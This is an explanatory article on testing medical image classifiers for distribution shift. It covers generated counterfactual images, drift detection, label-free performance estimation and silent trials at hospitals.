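Classifiers trained on IDC images did substantially worse on Philips images, while those trained on Philips images did better on IDC images. The counterfactuals correctly predicted the direction of both changes. On Philips images, the change in average precision they predicted differed from the real change by 0.017 on average, compared with at least 0.041 for the classical perturbations. On IDC images, the average error was 0.032, about the same as for Gaussian blur (0.031).

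The mammography counterfactuals usually predicted the right direction but underestimated the drop, especially for the Senograph 2000D scanner. The average error in AUC for that scanner was 0.031, barely better than the 0.033 from changing the images' gamma. A hospital that relied on the predicted drop could approve a classifier that fails its pass mark on real images.

The classical perturbations were also at a disadvantage because Stammel and colleagues applied each at one fixed strength, whereas the generator was trained on images from the target scanner. Blur and noise matched to that scanner might have predicted the changes better.

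### What the correlations can support

Stammel and colleagues present the correlations as descriptive and give no p-values, because the observations are not independent. There are 18 observations for each single change in the X-rays, 36 for the combined change and 27 for mammography. Many of these observations share a network design, training procedure and set of test images. The 18 scanner observations, for example, come from only two directions of change. The "real" changes are also uncertain, because one of the matched sets contained only 54 pneumonia cases.

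A high r doesn't require accurate predictions, because r would be exactly 1 even if every real drop were twice the predicted one. A high r can also come mainly from predicting whether accuracy will rise or fall. Suppose nine classifiers lose accuracy and nine gain it, and a test separates the two groups perfectly but orders the classifiers within each group at random. Of the 153 possible pairs, 81 contain one classifier from each group, so τ would average 81/153 = 0.53. The reported τ for X-ray scanners was 0.49, which is good evidence that the test can show which scanner change will reduce accuracy, but gives little reason to use the test to choose among classifiers trained on the same scanner. The results for sex and for the combined change are more encouraging, because their τ values exceed the averages given by the same calculation, 0.53 and 0.77 respectively.

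The method can't portray a scanner that is absent from the generator's training data, because the decoder has no setting for it. Stammel and colleagues trained their generators on images from every group in the experiment, including the target scanners, although they kept the test patients out. A hospital therefore still needs images from the new scanner, but it doesn't need diagnostic labels for them. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of images needed by adapting a generator trained on another dataset. Their method could still make controlled changes to the patient's sex in an image with 10% of the target dataset's training images.

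### Editing chosen regions

*RadEdit* uses generated images to test whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. It removes the disease from an X-ray and leaves the suspected shortcut in place, so the correct label changes from positive to negative. A classifier that relies on the shortcut will still label the image positive.

The edits come from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images in small steps and can follow a text description while doing so. The RadEdit team trained theirs on 487,680 chest X-rays. To edit an image, the method first converts it to noise in a way that can be reversed, then removes the noise under two masks. The model follows a prompt, such as one for a normal X-ray, inside the "edit" mask, and the method restores the original content inside the "keep" mask after every step. The model can adjust areas outside both masks without following the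 prompt, which avoids visible seams.

In the first experiment, every COVID-19 image came from one source and every negative image from another. The team removed the signs of COVID-19 from positive images, producing 2,774 negative images that still had the first source's markers and framing. The second experiment concerned chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax (collapsed lung). The real test set had only 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, and editing produced 628 more.

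| Classifier | Real test set | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, separate sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, single source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax, ordinary training | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, also trained to outline drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The second classifier in each pair is a control. If faults in the edited images had caused the first classifier's failures, the second should have failed too, unless the faults affected only the first. The second was much more accurate, so a shortcut is the best explanation. However, accuracy on the edited images doesn't predict accuracy in a hospital, because these sets contain only negatives chosen to expose the shortcut.

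The team also added abnormalities to healthy X-rays to test models that outline the lungs. The Dice score measures how closely a model's outline overlaps with the correct one. Adding a pacemaker lowered it by 12.4 points for a model trained mostly on healthy patients and by 8.2 points for one trained on a wider range of patients.

RadEdit needs masks, which experts may have to draw, and it can only separate features that don't overlap. Xing and colleagues note that masks can't capture changes that affect the whole image, such as a different view. Masks also can't capture a new scanner's contrast and noise.

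### Tissue slides, skin and wildlife

*CPathOGen* (Singhal and Rai, 2026) generates tiles of breast tissue with separate controls for cell position, nucleus shape and stain colour. The tiles share these properties with real ones but do not reconstruct them. As a check on the generator, three cell-detection programs counted the cells in its tiles, and their counts correlated with the requested numbers at 0.91 to 0.95. Agreement on each cell type was weaker, at 0.53 to 0.61 for the two programs that identify types.

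Changing the stain's brightness altered the predicted cancer subtype in 35% to 39% of comparisons, depending on the network. Rotating a tile, which can't change the actual subtype, altered the prediction in 15% to 29%. Much of the apparent sensitivity to stain may therefore be general instability. A diagnosis that averages many tiles would change less often. The most accurate network, UNI2-h, also had the largest average shift in its predicted probabilities when the stain changed.

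*Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) generated 81,600 melanoma images from text descriptions of the patient's sex, age and skin type, rather than by editing real images. It tested three classifiers on the generated images and on images of real melanomas, and compared their sensitivity for men and women.

| Classifier | Generated: men, women | Real: men, women |
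|---|---|---|
| DeepGuide | 6.0%, 4.9% | 24.3%, 18.1% |
| MelaNet | 67.1%, 65.9% | 63.0%, 54.2% |
| SkinLesionDensenet | 42.7%, 52.6% | 37.3%, 53.0% |

The generated images showed which sex each classifier favoured but understated the gap every time. They were less useful for skin type, because requesting a darker type did not produce darker skin. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that realistic generated images help in checking fairness. Their figures support using such images to find a possible bias, which testers should then confirm and measure with real images.

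*S-SYNTH* (Kim, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2024) renders images of skin from an anatomical model with adjustable hair, skin colour and blood content. Models that outline lesions showed similar comparative trends on the rendered and real images.

There is very little evidence for environmental images. *EarthSynth* (2025) recombines objects and backgrounds from satellite scenes, and *Generating Synthetic Wildlife Health Data from Camera Trap Imagery* (2026) produces pictures of animals with hair loss or in poor condition, but both create training data. No published study appears to have compared a wildlife or satellite classifier's scores on counterfactual images with its scores on real images of the same change. A reserve could edit snow into its summer photographs with a keep mask over each muntjac. But the mask would also preserve the animal's reddish summer coat, which turns greyer in winter,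 so the test would cover only the change in background.

### Checking for erased disease and other faults

Like heavy blur, a generator can erase a small patch of pneumonia, and it can also add one that wasn't there. Xing and colleagues used four generators to change the view position in chest X-rays, then ran a separate classifier to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. The classifier's output matched the original effusion label in only 71% to 76% of images. Some of the mismatches are probably classifier errors, so a tester should also run the classifier on the unedited images.

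A classifier may recognise disease in generated images even if the signs are medically incorrect. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), a classifier trained on real images recognised 83% of generated melanomas, but it could have relied on a shortcut that the generator had reproduced. Expert review is a better check. A radiologist can read originals and counterfactuals in random order without knowing which are which, and the tester can compare the diagnoses for each pair. If the diagnosis is the same within each of 100 randomly chosen pairs, the true rate of change could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Stammel and colleagues leave expert review to future work, as do Singhal and Rai.

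Blur or other traces left by the generator may also affect the classifier's scores. To measure this effect, the tester passes each image through the generator without changing any attribute and runs the classifier on the reconstruction. Suppose sensitivity is 90% on the originals, 86% on unchanged reconstructions and 78% on counterfactuals. Four percentage points of the drop come from reconstruction, so only about eight can be attributed to the new scanner. If the scores on reconstructions are much lower than on the originals, the generator isn't good enough for the test. Stammel and colleagues don't report this comparison, but reconstruction blur alone would not easily explain why their counterfactuals correctly predicted better scores on IDC images.

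Editing one attribute of an image may also change others that occur with it in the training data. When the RadEdit team used LANCE, which edits without masks, to remove a pneumothorax, LANCE also removed the chest drain. A tester using those images would have missed the classifier's reliance on the drain. Automatic scoring may not catch this problem. RadEdit scores how well the change in the image matches the change in its text description and discards poor matches, but the paper warns that this score relies on a potentially biased model and is not suited to detecting such artefacts.

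Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, trace some of these unwanted changes to the way diffusion models strengthen an edit. At each step, the usual method calculates

n = n₀ + w(n₁ − n₀),

where n₀ is the model's noise estimate without the attributes, n₁ is its estimate with them, and w sets the strength. Raising w exaggerates every attribute, including those that should stay the same. In mammograms, changing breast density this way also added circular skin markers. Xia and colleagues instead give the attributes that should change and those that should not separate weights. When they changed the recorded sex in chest X-rays, the AUC for recognising other attributes rose by 10.7 points with the usual method, a sign that the generator had exaggerated them, and by 0.6 points with separate weights.

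A tester can look for such changes by running a separate classifier for each recorded attribute on the images before and after the edit. If an edit meant to change only the scanner also makes patients look older, the tester can't attribute the drop in the pneumonia classifier's score to the scanner alone. This check misses attributes that nobody recorded, so the tester should also subtract some originals from their counterfactuals and look at where the images differ.

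## Using unlabelled images from the deployment site

Images from the deployment site are more realistic than any simulated substitute, and a hospital can export a batch long before its radiologists have time to label it. An unlabelled batch can show whether the images differ from those used to validate the classifier and, to some extent, what kind of drift has occurred. It can also be used to estimate accuracy, but every such estimate relies on an assumption that the images alone can't confirm. The batch covers only the conditions at the site when the images were taken.

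### Detecting drift

To detect drift, the tester compares the site's images with a reference set, usually the labelled images the developers used to validate the classifier. A two-sample test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same distribution.

The classifier's outputs are the easiest to compare. For each class, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores in the reference set and the site's set. Suppose 60% of the reference X-rays have a pneumonia score below 0.2, compared with 45% of the site's X-rays, and the gap is smaller at every other score. The test statistic is 0.15. With 500 images in each set, chance alone produces a gap above 0.086 about 5% of the time, so the tester would report drift.

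The tester can also compare the images' features, the numerical summaries that an encoder produces. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart the two sets of features are:

MMD² = mean k(r, r′) + mean k(s, s′) − 2 × mean k(r, s),

where r and r′ are reference images, s and s′ are site images, and k measures how similar two images' features are. The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution. To judge whether it is unusually large, software shuffles the images between the sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ as much as the real ones.

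*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* compares these tests on chest X-rays from PadChest. The team resampled the images to raise the share with pneumonia from 4% to 20%, to lower the share of women, or to lower the share from Philips machines. With 1,000 images, the feature test detected the change in prevalence in 65% of trials and the other two changes in every trial. The output test detected the three changes in an average of 60% of trials. Together, the two tests detected the changes in nearly all trials, using a stricter significance level to allow for the extra comparisons.

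The feature test worked best with a self-supervised encoder, which learns from images without labels. A network trained to diagnose disease learns features specific to that task, so it can miss other differences between images. In some cases, an encoder trained only on everyday photographs did better than one trained on the type of medical image being tested, so a hospital can use a free, ready-made encoder.

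Both tests assume that images are independent, so they report drift too often when many photographs come from one camera trap. A reserve should keep each camera's photographs together when shuffling them between the sets.

Zech and colleagues showed that a network can recognise a hospital from its X-rays, so the feature test will almost certainly find a difference at a new hospital. The hospital then needs to know what kind of difference it is and whether it matters.

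### Identifying the type of drift

A change in prevalence and a change of scanner can shift the classifier's outputs in similar ways. The same paper proposes a procedure for telling them apart:

1. Run the output and feature tests. If neither finds a difference, report no drift.
2. Estimate the prevalence at the site from the classifier's outputs.
3. Resample the labelled reference images to match that prevalence.
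4. Repeat the feature test. If the difference has disappeared, report prevalence shift alone.
5. If the difference remains, the images themselves have changed. Repeat the output test. If the outputs differed before resampling but no longer do, report prevalence shift as well. Otherwise, report a change in the images alone.

Tests of this method used chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. With 500 images, or 250 four-image exams for mammograms, the method correctly identified prevalence shift in 91% of trials on average and a change of scanner, site or patient sex in 87%. When prevalence and patient sex changed together, it was right in 75% of trials.

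A new hospital usually differs in several ways at once, so the 75% figure is probably the most relevant. If the procedure mistakes a mixed shift for a pure prevalence shift, the hospital may adjust the classifier's probabilities for prevalence alone, which can make them much less reliable, according to the paper. The tests also used fairly large shifts, and smaller ones need more images. The smallest pure prevalence shift in the X-ray tests was 16 percentage points, while prevalence in the earlier example falls by nine points, from 10% to 1%.

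The procedure can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, because both change the images. The hospital can check its records for the scanner model and the patients' ages, but some changes may not be recorded.

### Harmless drift and hidden failures

A significant result is evidence that two sets of images differ, but not that the classifier is less accurate. With 50,000 images in each set, a gap of just 0.009 is significant in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Repeated testing also causes false alarms. A hospital that tested weekly at the 5% level would expect two or three a year even if nothing had changed.

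Real drift can also be harmless. Suppose new software prints the date in the corner of every X-ray, and the classifier's preprocessing crops the corners. The feature test will detect the date, but every score will stay the same. Some changes help, as when the elastography update described earlier improved two of three models. A pure prevalence shift changes the distribution of outputs but not the sensitivity or specificity.

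Missing a drop in accuracy is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. If radiologists adopt a broader definition of pneumonia, the classifier's accuracy can fall without any change in the images, so neither test can detect it. A serious failure on a small group of images is also easy to miss. If a new portable scanner supplies 2% of the X-rays, its images may barely affect a comparison of the whole batch, even if the classifier gets most of them wrong.

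Dombrowski and colleagues therefore advise re-evaluating a classifier's performance after detecting drift. The obvious way is to test it on labelled images, but several methods try to assess performance without labels.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting recalculates the accuracy on the reference set, giving more weight to the kinds of image that are more common at the new site. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on images from scanner A and 70% accurate on images from scanner B. If 80% of the reference images come from A and 20% from B, its overall accuracy is

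0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 86%.

The new hospital's batch has 30% from A and 70% from B, so the estimate becomes

0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 76%.

Each reference image x has the weight w(x) = p_site(x) / p_ref(x), which is how common such images are at the site divided by how common they are in the reference set. Here the weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for A and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for B. Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. 1,000 reference images weighted this way give about as precise an estimate as 390 equally weighted ones, according to a standard approximation, (Σw)² / Σw². Nobody can calculate the exact ratio for whole images, so testers usually estimate it from a summary such as the scanner, the image features or the classifier's confidence.

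The method assumes covariate shift, in which the correct label for a given image has not changed. It also requires the reference set to include every kind of image found at the site, and the summary to capture the differences that affect accuracy. Suppose the new hospital uses scanner B mainly for patients too ill to leave their beds, and the classifier is only 50% accurate on scanner B's X-rays there. The true accuracy is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 62%, but the estimate is still 76%. The tester could correct this by also weighting for bedside X-rays, if the reference set contains some. If many of the site's images come from a third scanner missing from the reference set, no choice of weights can correct the estimate.

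For a pure prevalence shift, the right weights depend only on the class. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that weighting by class and weighting by image can give different answers from the same data. In a simplified version of the pneumonia example, 100 of 1,000 reference X-rays show pneumonia. A lung shadow appears in 90 of these and in 90 of the 900 others, and the classifier flags every X-ray with a shadow. At the new site, shadows appear in 26% of X-rays, compared with 18% in the reference set.

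| Assumed cause of the extra shadows | Estimated prevalence | Estimated accuracy | Estimated PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pneumonia, with the same appearance | 20% | 90% | 69% |
| More shadows of every kind, half still due to pneumonia | 14% | 86% | 50% |

Both rows fit the unlabelled X-rays perfectly, so a tester who does not know which cause applies can't choose between them by collecting more unlabelled images.

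### Thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues propose another method, average thresholded confidence, that uses only the classifier's confidence. The tester chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of validation images below it equals the classifier's error rate on those images. The estimated error rate at the new site is the share of its images below the same threshold.

For example, if the classifier is wrong on 20% of the validation images, the tester sets the threshold so that 20% of them fall below it. If 35% of the images at the new site fall below that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 65%. The images below the threshold do not have to be the ones the classifier got wrong, as long as the two groups are the same size.

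This rule worked well on several benchmarks. For satellite images from other years and regions, its estimates were off by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Averaging the classifier's confidence gave an error of 12.8 points, even after calibration on the original data. But the rule did worse when the test images showed subgroups absent from the training data. On a benchmark of 17 groups of living things, its average error was 4.2 points for familiar subgroups and 11.4 points for unfamiliar ones.

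The method assumes that the share of images below the threshold will match the error rate at the new site, as it does on the validation images. A species that the classifier has no class for can break this assumption. Suppose the classifier is 80% accurate on the validation images, and 20% of the photographs at a new reserve show Chinese water deer, which it confidently labels as muntjac. The other 80% behave like the validation images, so a fifth of them, or 16% of the total, fall below the threshold. The estimated accuracy is therefore 84%, higher than on the validation images, but the true figure is 0.8 × 80% = 64%. Confident errors of this kind occurred in the Japanese camera-trap test.

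An estimate can also be too low. A camera with less contrast might reduce the classifier's confidence in every photograph without changing its answers. If that pushed 35% of the images below the threshold, the estimate would be 65% even though accuracy was still 80%.

Garg and colleagues analysed a toy model with one reliable feature and one shortcut. In this model, the method estimates accuracy correctly when the shortcut's link with the label weakens, which is encouraging for classifiers that rely on hospital markers. But it overestimates accuracy when the strongest values of the reliable feature disappear, as could happen at a hospital whose patients come in with earlier, fainter pneumonia.

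### MOVAL and the problem of sensitivity

For a screening tool, accuracy matters less than sensitivity, which few label-free methods estimate. MOVAL, a free software package, tries to estimate sensitivity. Classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, as Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. A single threshold for all classes hides this difference, so MOVAL uses labelled validation images to adjust confidence separately for each predicted class. Its recommended version averages the results of three estimation methods.

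The paper tests MOVAL on three classification tasks. Two use everyday photographs with 95 artificial corruptions. The third is the only medical task and uses images of skin lesions from seven outside collections. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points, first for the best existing method and then for MOVAL.

| Task | Error in estimated accuracy | Error in estimated sensitivity |
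|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 5.0 → 2.8 | 18.9 → 9.5 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.7 → 2.5 | 14.3 → 15.1 |
| Skin lesions, 7 classes | 6.9 → 3.9 | 24.9 → 23.0 |
| Average | 4.86 → 3.09 | 19.37 → 15.84 |

The accuracy estimates improved on all three tasks. For skin lesions they were off by about 4 points, which could make them useful for detecting a large drop in accuracy. Nearly all the improvement in the sensitivity estimates came from the ten-class task with artificially corrupted photographs. The sensitivity estimates for skin lesions were still off by 23 points on average.

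Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it depends on the positive images that the classifier missed. MOVAL estimates it by adding up the probabilities of disease for the flagged images and dividing by the total for all images. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 X-rays, with an average probability of 0.50, and gives the other 900 an average probability of 0.01. It is then expected to find 50 cases and miss 9, so its estimated sensitivity is 50/59 = 85%. If the correct average for the unflagged X-rays is 0.03, the expected number of missed cases is 27 and the sensitivity is 50/77 = 65%. The error of two percentage points in the average probability makes the estimated sensitivity 20 points too high, but the estimated accuracy only 1.8 points too high (94.1% instead of 92.3%).

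A clinic therefore can't use such an estimate to approve a screening tool. If the pass mark is a sensitivity of 85% and the estimate is 90%, an overestimate of 23 points would mean the true sensitivity is 67%. Among 1,000 people with cancer, the tool would miss 330 instead of the expected 100. The 23-point figure is an average over lesion types, so the error for melanoma alone could be smaller or larger. A low estimate is still a good reason to investigate before proceeding.

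Tests on artificial changes can also make an estimator look more accurate than it is. MOVAL estimates how well a network outlines brain lesions, as measured by the Dice score. Its average error was 2.1 points on 83 artificial changes but 25.5 points on images from 12 other scanners.

Li and colleagues intend the method for acquisition shift, with similar patients and the same labelling rules at both sites. They recommend manual review or more labels if the estimate falls below the pass mark, if different measures of confidence disagree, or if the estimated prevalence has changed a lot. They treat the estimated PPV as only a rough indication when the disease is very rare.

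### Using other models as a check

The estimates above rely partly or wholly on the classifier's own outputs, which drift can distort. An alternative is to train a second copy from a different random seed and use the share of images on which the two disagree as the estimated error rate. If they disagree on 12% of the images, the estimated accuracy is 88%. But two copies trained on the same data may learn the same shortcut, such as relying on chest tubes, and the estimate will miss errors they both make.

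*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a foundation model for the comparison, because such a model was trained on different data from the classifier. The method, FRAP, combines the two models' predictions and estimates performance from how well the classifier agrees with the combination. On general image benchmarks, the estimates were off by an average of 6.53 points with CLIP and 7.32 with another foundation model, compared with 6.72 for the best existing method. The benefit is small and depends on the choice of foundation model, and none of the benchmarks was medical.

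### Ranking models without labels

A hospital with several candidate models may only need to know which will do best. Ranking the models is easier than estimating each one's accuracy, because an error that affects every estimate equally doesn't change their order. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, ranked six foundation models for detecting pneumonia in PadChest X-rays. Their labelled images came from three other collections.

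The method, which builds on an earlier framework called SUDO, divides the new hospital's images into groups by predicted probability. For each group, it temporarily labels every image as healthy and trains a simple classifier to separate the group from labelled pneumonia images. It then relabels every image in the group as pneumonia and trains a second classifier to separate the group from labelled healthy images. Both classifiers are tested on labelled images held back from the original collection. If the group is mostly healthy, the first classifier works much better than the second, whereas the two perform about equally if the group is mixed. A model that separates healthy from sick patients well produces groups dominated by one class, and so gets a higher score.

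When each model had a small classifier trained on the labelled collection, the label-free ranking had a rank correlation of 0.943 with the true ranking in all three cases, which for six models means that one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. Ranking the models by their AUC on held-out images from the labelled collection was simpler and about as good overall, with correlations of 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829. The label-free method did better when few held-out images were available. With 100 images from the NIH collection, its correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for ranking by AUC.

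The result is promising but covers one disease and one target hospital. Larrea and colleagues matched the share of pneumonia cases in PadChest to that in the labelled collection. A hospital without labels could not do this, although Larrea and colleagues say the method does not require it. They also kept the full training set when they reduced the number of held-out images, so the experiment does not show how the method would work for a hospital with only 100 labelled images in total. A ranking also can't show whether the best model is good enough to use.

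### When patients and data faults change together

A batch of site images can reflect both a change in the patients and a fault in the data. For example, a hospital might start treating older patients in the same month that an export error darkens its X-rays. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. The study uses customer records rather than images, so its evidence for image classifiers is indirect.

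They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which matches each new record to a similar old one and assumes the old label still applies. Importance weighting is suited to cases where the customers change, while optimal transport is suited to cases where a fault alters the records of the same customers. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

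| Change | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault set half the activity records to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only for the change it assumes. When both changes occurred, assuming unchanged performance gave a better estimate than either correction, probably because the two effects partly cancelled out.

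Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the known fault in labelled reference data and also adjusting for the change in population. They report that separating the two causes generally improved the estimates in tests with simulated faults. A hospital could similarly darken its labelled reference X-rays to match the export error and then weight them by patient age. It would first have to discover the fault, which is more likely to show up in its software logs than in the images.

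### What unlabelled images cannot reveal

No label-free method can detect every change in the relation between image and label. Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is run on 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show pneumonia. It detects 90 cases and correctly classifies 810 X-rays as negative, so its accuracy is 90%. A second hospital has exactly the same X-rays, but its radiologists use a broader definition of pneumonia that adds 80 faint cases, all of which the classifier labels negative. The classifier now detects only 90 of 180 cases, so its sensitivity is 50% and its accuracy 82%. A label-free method can't detect this drop because the images are identical at both hospitals.

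A label-free method receives the same images and scores from both hospitals, so it must give both the same accuracy estimate. An estimate of 90% is off by eight points at the second hospital, and an estimate of 86% is off by four points at both. A better algorithm cannot solve this, because the missing information is in the labels. More generally, Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy at the new site can be determined only if assumptions about the drift leave just one possible P(Y | X) there.

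A small labelled sample can expose a wrong assumption behind a label-free estimate. Suppose the second hospital has a label-free accuracy estimate of 90%, and its radiologists label 100 randomly chosen X-rays under their own definition. If the classifier is right on 82 of them, the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 73% to 88%, which excludes the estimate. If the true accuracy is 82%, the interval would exclude 90% about three times in four with a sample of 100, and about nine times in ten with a sample of 200.

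The labels must be independent of the classifier and follow the definition that the hospital will use. A radiologist who sees the classifier's answer first may repeat its mistakes. The sample should also be random, because choosing only X-rays on which the classifier had low confidence would leave out its confident errors.

Checking sensitivity takes more labels. At 18% prevalence, a random sample of 200 X-rays would contain about 36 cases, enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 50% from one of 90%. At 1% prevalence, it would contain about two, so the hospital would have to add confirmed cases, as described earlier.

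## Running the classifier on site before its output is used

A labelled batch from the new site can expose a wrong accuracy estimate, but someone still has to select and export it. A silent trial, which many hospitals call shadow mode, instead runs the classifier on live images as they arrive and withholds its output from the people making decisions. These images, like those in an exported batch, are highly realistic but cover only the conditions at the site at the time.

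*STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review by the university's researchers, who found that methods varied greatly and that no formal guidelines exist. Some trials reported measures with no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Without formal guidelines, a hospital has to write its own protocol.

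### Setting up the trial

1. Freeze the classifier, including its preprocessing, software versions and operating point, and record the pass mark.
2. Connect it to the live image stream, with a written rule for which images it should receive.
3. Store every score where the staff treating patients can't see it.
4. Log every eligible image, including those the classifier rejected or never received.
5. Have experts label the images without seeing the scores.
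6. Once the trial has the planned number of cases, compare the results with the pass mark.

Freezing a model's parameters does not guarantee the same results at every site. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs imaging models at six Canadian hospitals. The team found that the same model could give different results with different PyTorch libraries, the software that runs the network, because some of these libraries process images differently. They now supply ten benchmark exams with each model, and each hospital uses them to check that its installation reproduces the original predictions.

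If the team changes anything during the trial, even the threshold, it should start again with new images. The team should also decide before the trial what to do if a labeller finds a serious condition that the patient's doctors missed.

Campanella and colleagues' software automates much of this for tissue slides. It searches the laboratory's records for new cases, submits each slide once, retries failed runs and keeps a history of each slide. Three institutions used it to test EAGLE, which predicts from an ordinary stained slide whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the EGFR gene. The slides in such a trial did not exist when the developers finalised the model, so they can't have leaked into its training data, as *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* points out.

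### Faults that stored images hide

A stored test set contains only images that someone could retrieve, open and label. In a live run, some images never reach the classifier, and some results arrive too late to be useful. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists missing inputs, delays and the number of alerts among the things that silent evaluation can test but a retrospective study can't.

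Kadoury and colleagues give figures from live use at the Montreal Heart Institute, where clinicians can already see the output. In June and July 2026, three models that read X-ray videos of the heart's arteries generated 607 jobs, of which 92 (15.2%) failed. In every failure, the examination contained no video of the type the model needed. Rejecting these examinations was correct, but a hospital should check the reason for each rejection. If a classifier found 90% of the pneumonia X-rays it received, but 15% of all pneumonia X-rays never reached it, its sensitivity in practice would be 0.85 × 90% = 76.5%.

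The live stream also has the site's true case mix, so the trial can measure the PPV and the daily number of alerts directly instead of predicting them from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence.

### Kidney ultrasound in Toronto

The kidney ultrasound model mentioned earlier shows how badly a fault in the image feed can distort results. The model was meant to predict which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, would need surgery for a blockage. From August to December 2020, researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children ran it on new patients' scans while doctors treated the patients as usual, without seeing its predictions. The researchers later recorded which children the doctors had chosen to operate on. *The silent trial* gives these results for the version that used only images.

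| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the original dataset | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with corrected image files | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first trial, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61, and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed. The team suspected these differences were the cause and added age and kidney side to the model, but the AUC rose only to 0.51.

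The main cause was the file format. The original images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, only some of which had been processed. Running the new images through the original preprocessing did not help, but when the team also saved them as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUC rose to 0.84. The paper doesn't explain which property of the files mattered. The network may have relied on traces of JPEG compression, or the two formats may have stored brightness differently.

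There was still a problem with the classifier's threshold, which the corrected AUC did not show. The team had set it to give 90% sensitivity on validation images, but in the first trial the classifier had 99% sensitivity and only 26% specificity. Even in the second trial, only about one in five flagged scans came from an obstructed kidney.

The second trial, with 711 scans from 202 patients, was a fairer test than the corrected first one because the team had used the first trial's images to find the fault. The team had also added the first trial's data to the training set, so the rise from 0.84 to 0.92 may reflect retraining, different patients or both. The analysis treated repeated scans of the same child as independent, which makes its confidence intervals too narrow. Without the first trial, though, the hospital could have deployed a model that recommended surgery for every child.

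### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger evaluation that seven NHS trusts ran in shadow mode. The software, from Annalise.ai, looks for 124 findings on a chest X-ray, such as a mass or fluid around the lung, but "cancer" is not one of them. A hospital using it for triage has to choose which findings move an X-ray up the reporting queue.

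The trusts ran the software on 13,802 consecutive X-rays that GPs had requested in June and July 2024. Two months was too short to learn which of these patients had cancer. The team therefore estimated sensitivity from a separate set of X-rays taken in the same region between 2020 and 2022, from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer.

| Findings that trigger priority | Live X-rays prioritised | Sensitivity on stored cancers | Estimated specificity |
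|---|---|---|---|
| 18 with the strongest link to cancer | 10.8% | 90.8% | 90.0% |
| 32 chosen with clinicians' advice | 21.6% | 95.9% | 79.1% |
| All 41 of possible clinical significance | 37.9% | 97.3% | 62.7% |

Only the share of X-rays prioritised comes directly from the shadow run. To estimate specificity, the team assumed that 1% of the live X-rays, or 138, showed cancer. With the 32 findings, the software prioritised 2,987 X-rays. At a sensitivity of 95.9%, 132 of these would show cancer, leaving 2,855 false alarms among the 13,664 X-rays without cancer. Assuming a prevalence of 0.5% or 2% instead changes the specificity by less than one percentage point, so the estimate is reasonable even though nobody checked individual patients.

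The sensitivity estimate is less reliable. The stored set included only cancers for which the original radiology report described an abnormality, so it omitted those the radiologists had missed. Bramley and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 20% of lung cancers can't be detected on a chest X-ray. If the software prioritised none of those, its sensitivity for all lung cancers would be about 77%. The stored X-rays were also two to four years older than the live ones. If a trust had since installed a new detector that made tumours harder to recognise, the stored X-rays could not have shown the resulting drop in sensitivity.

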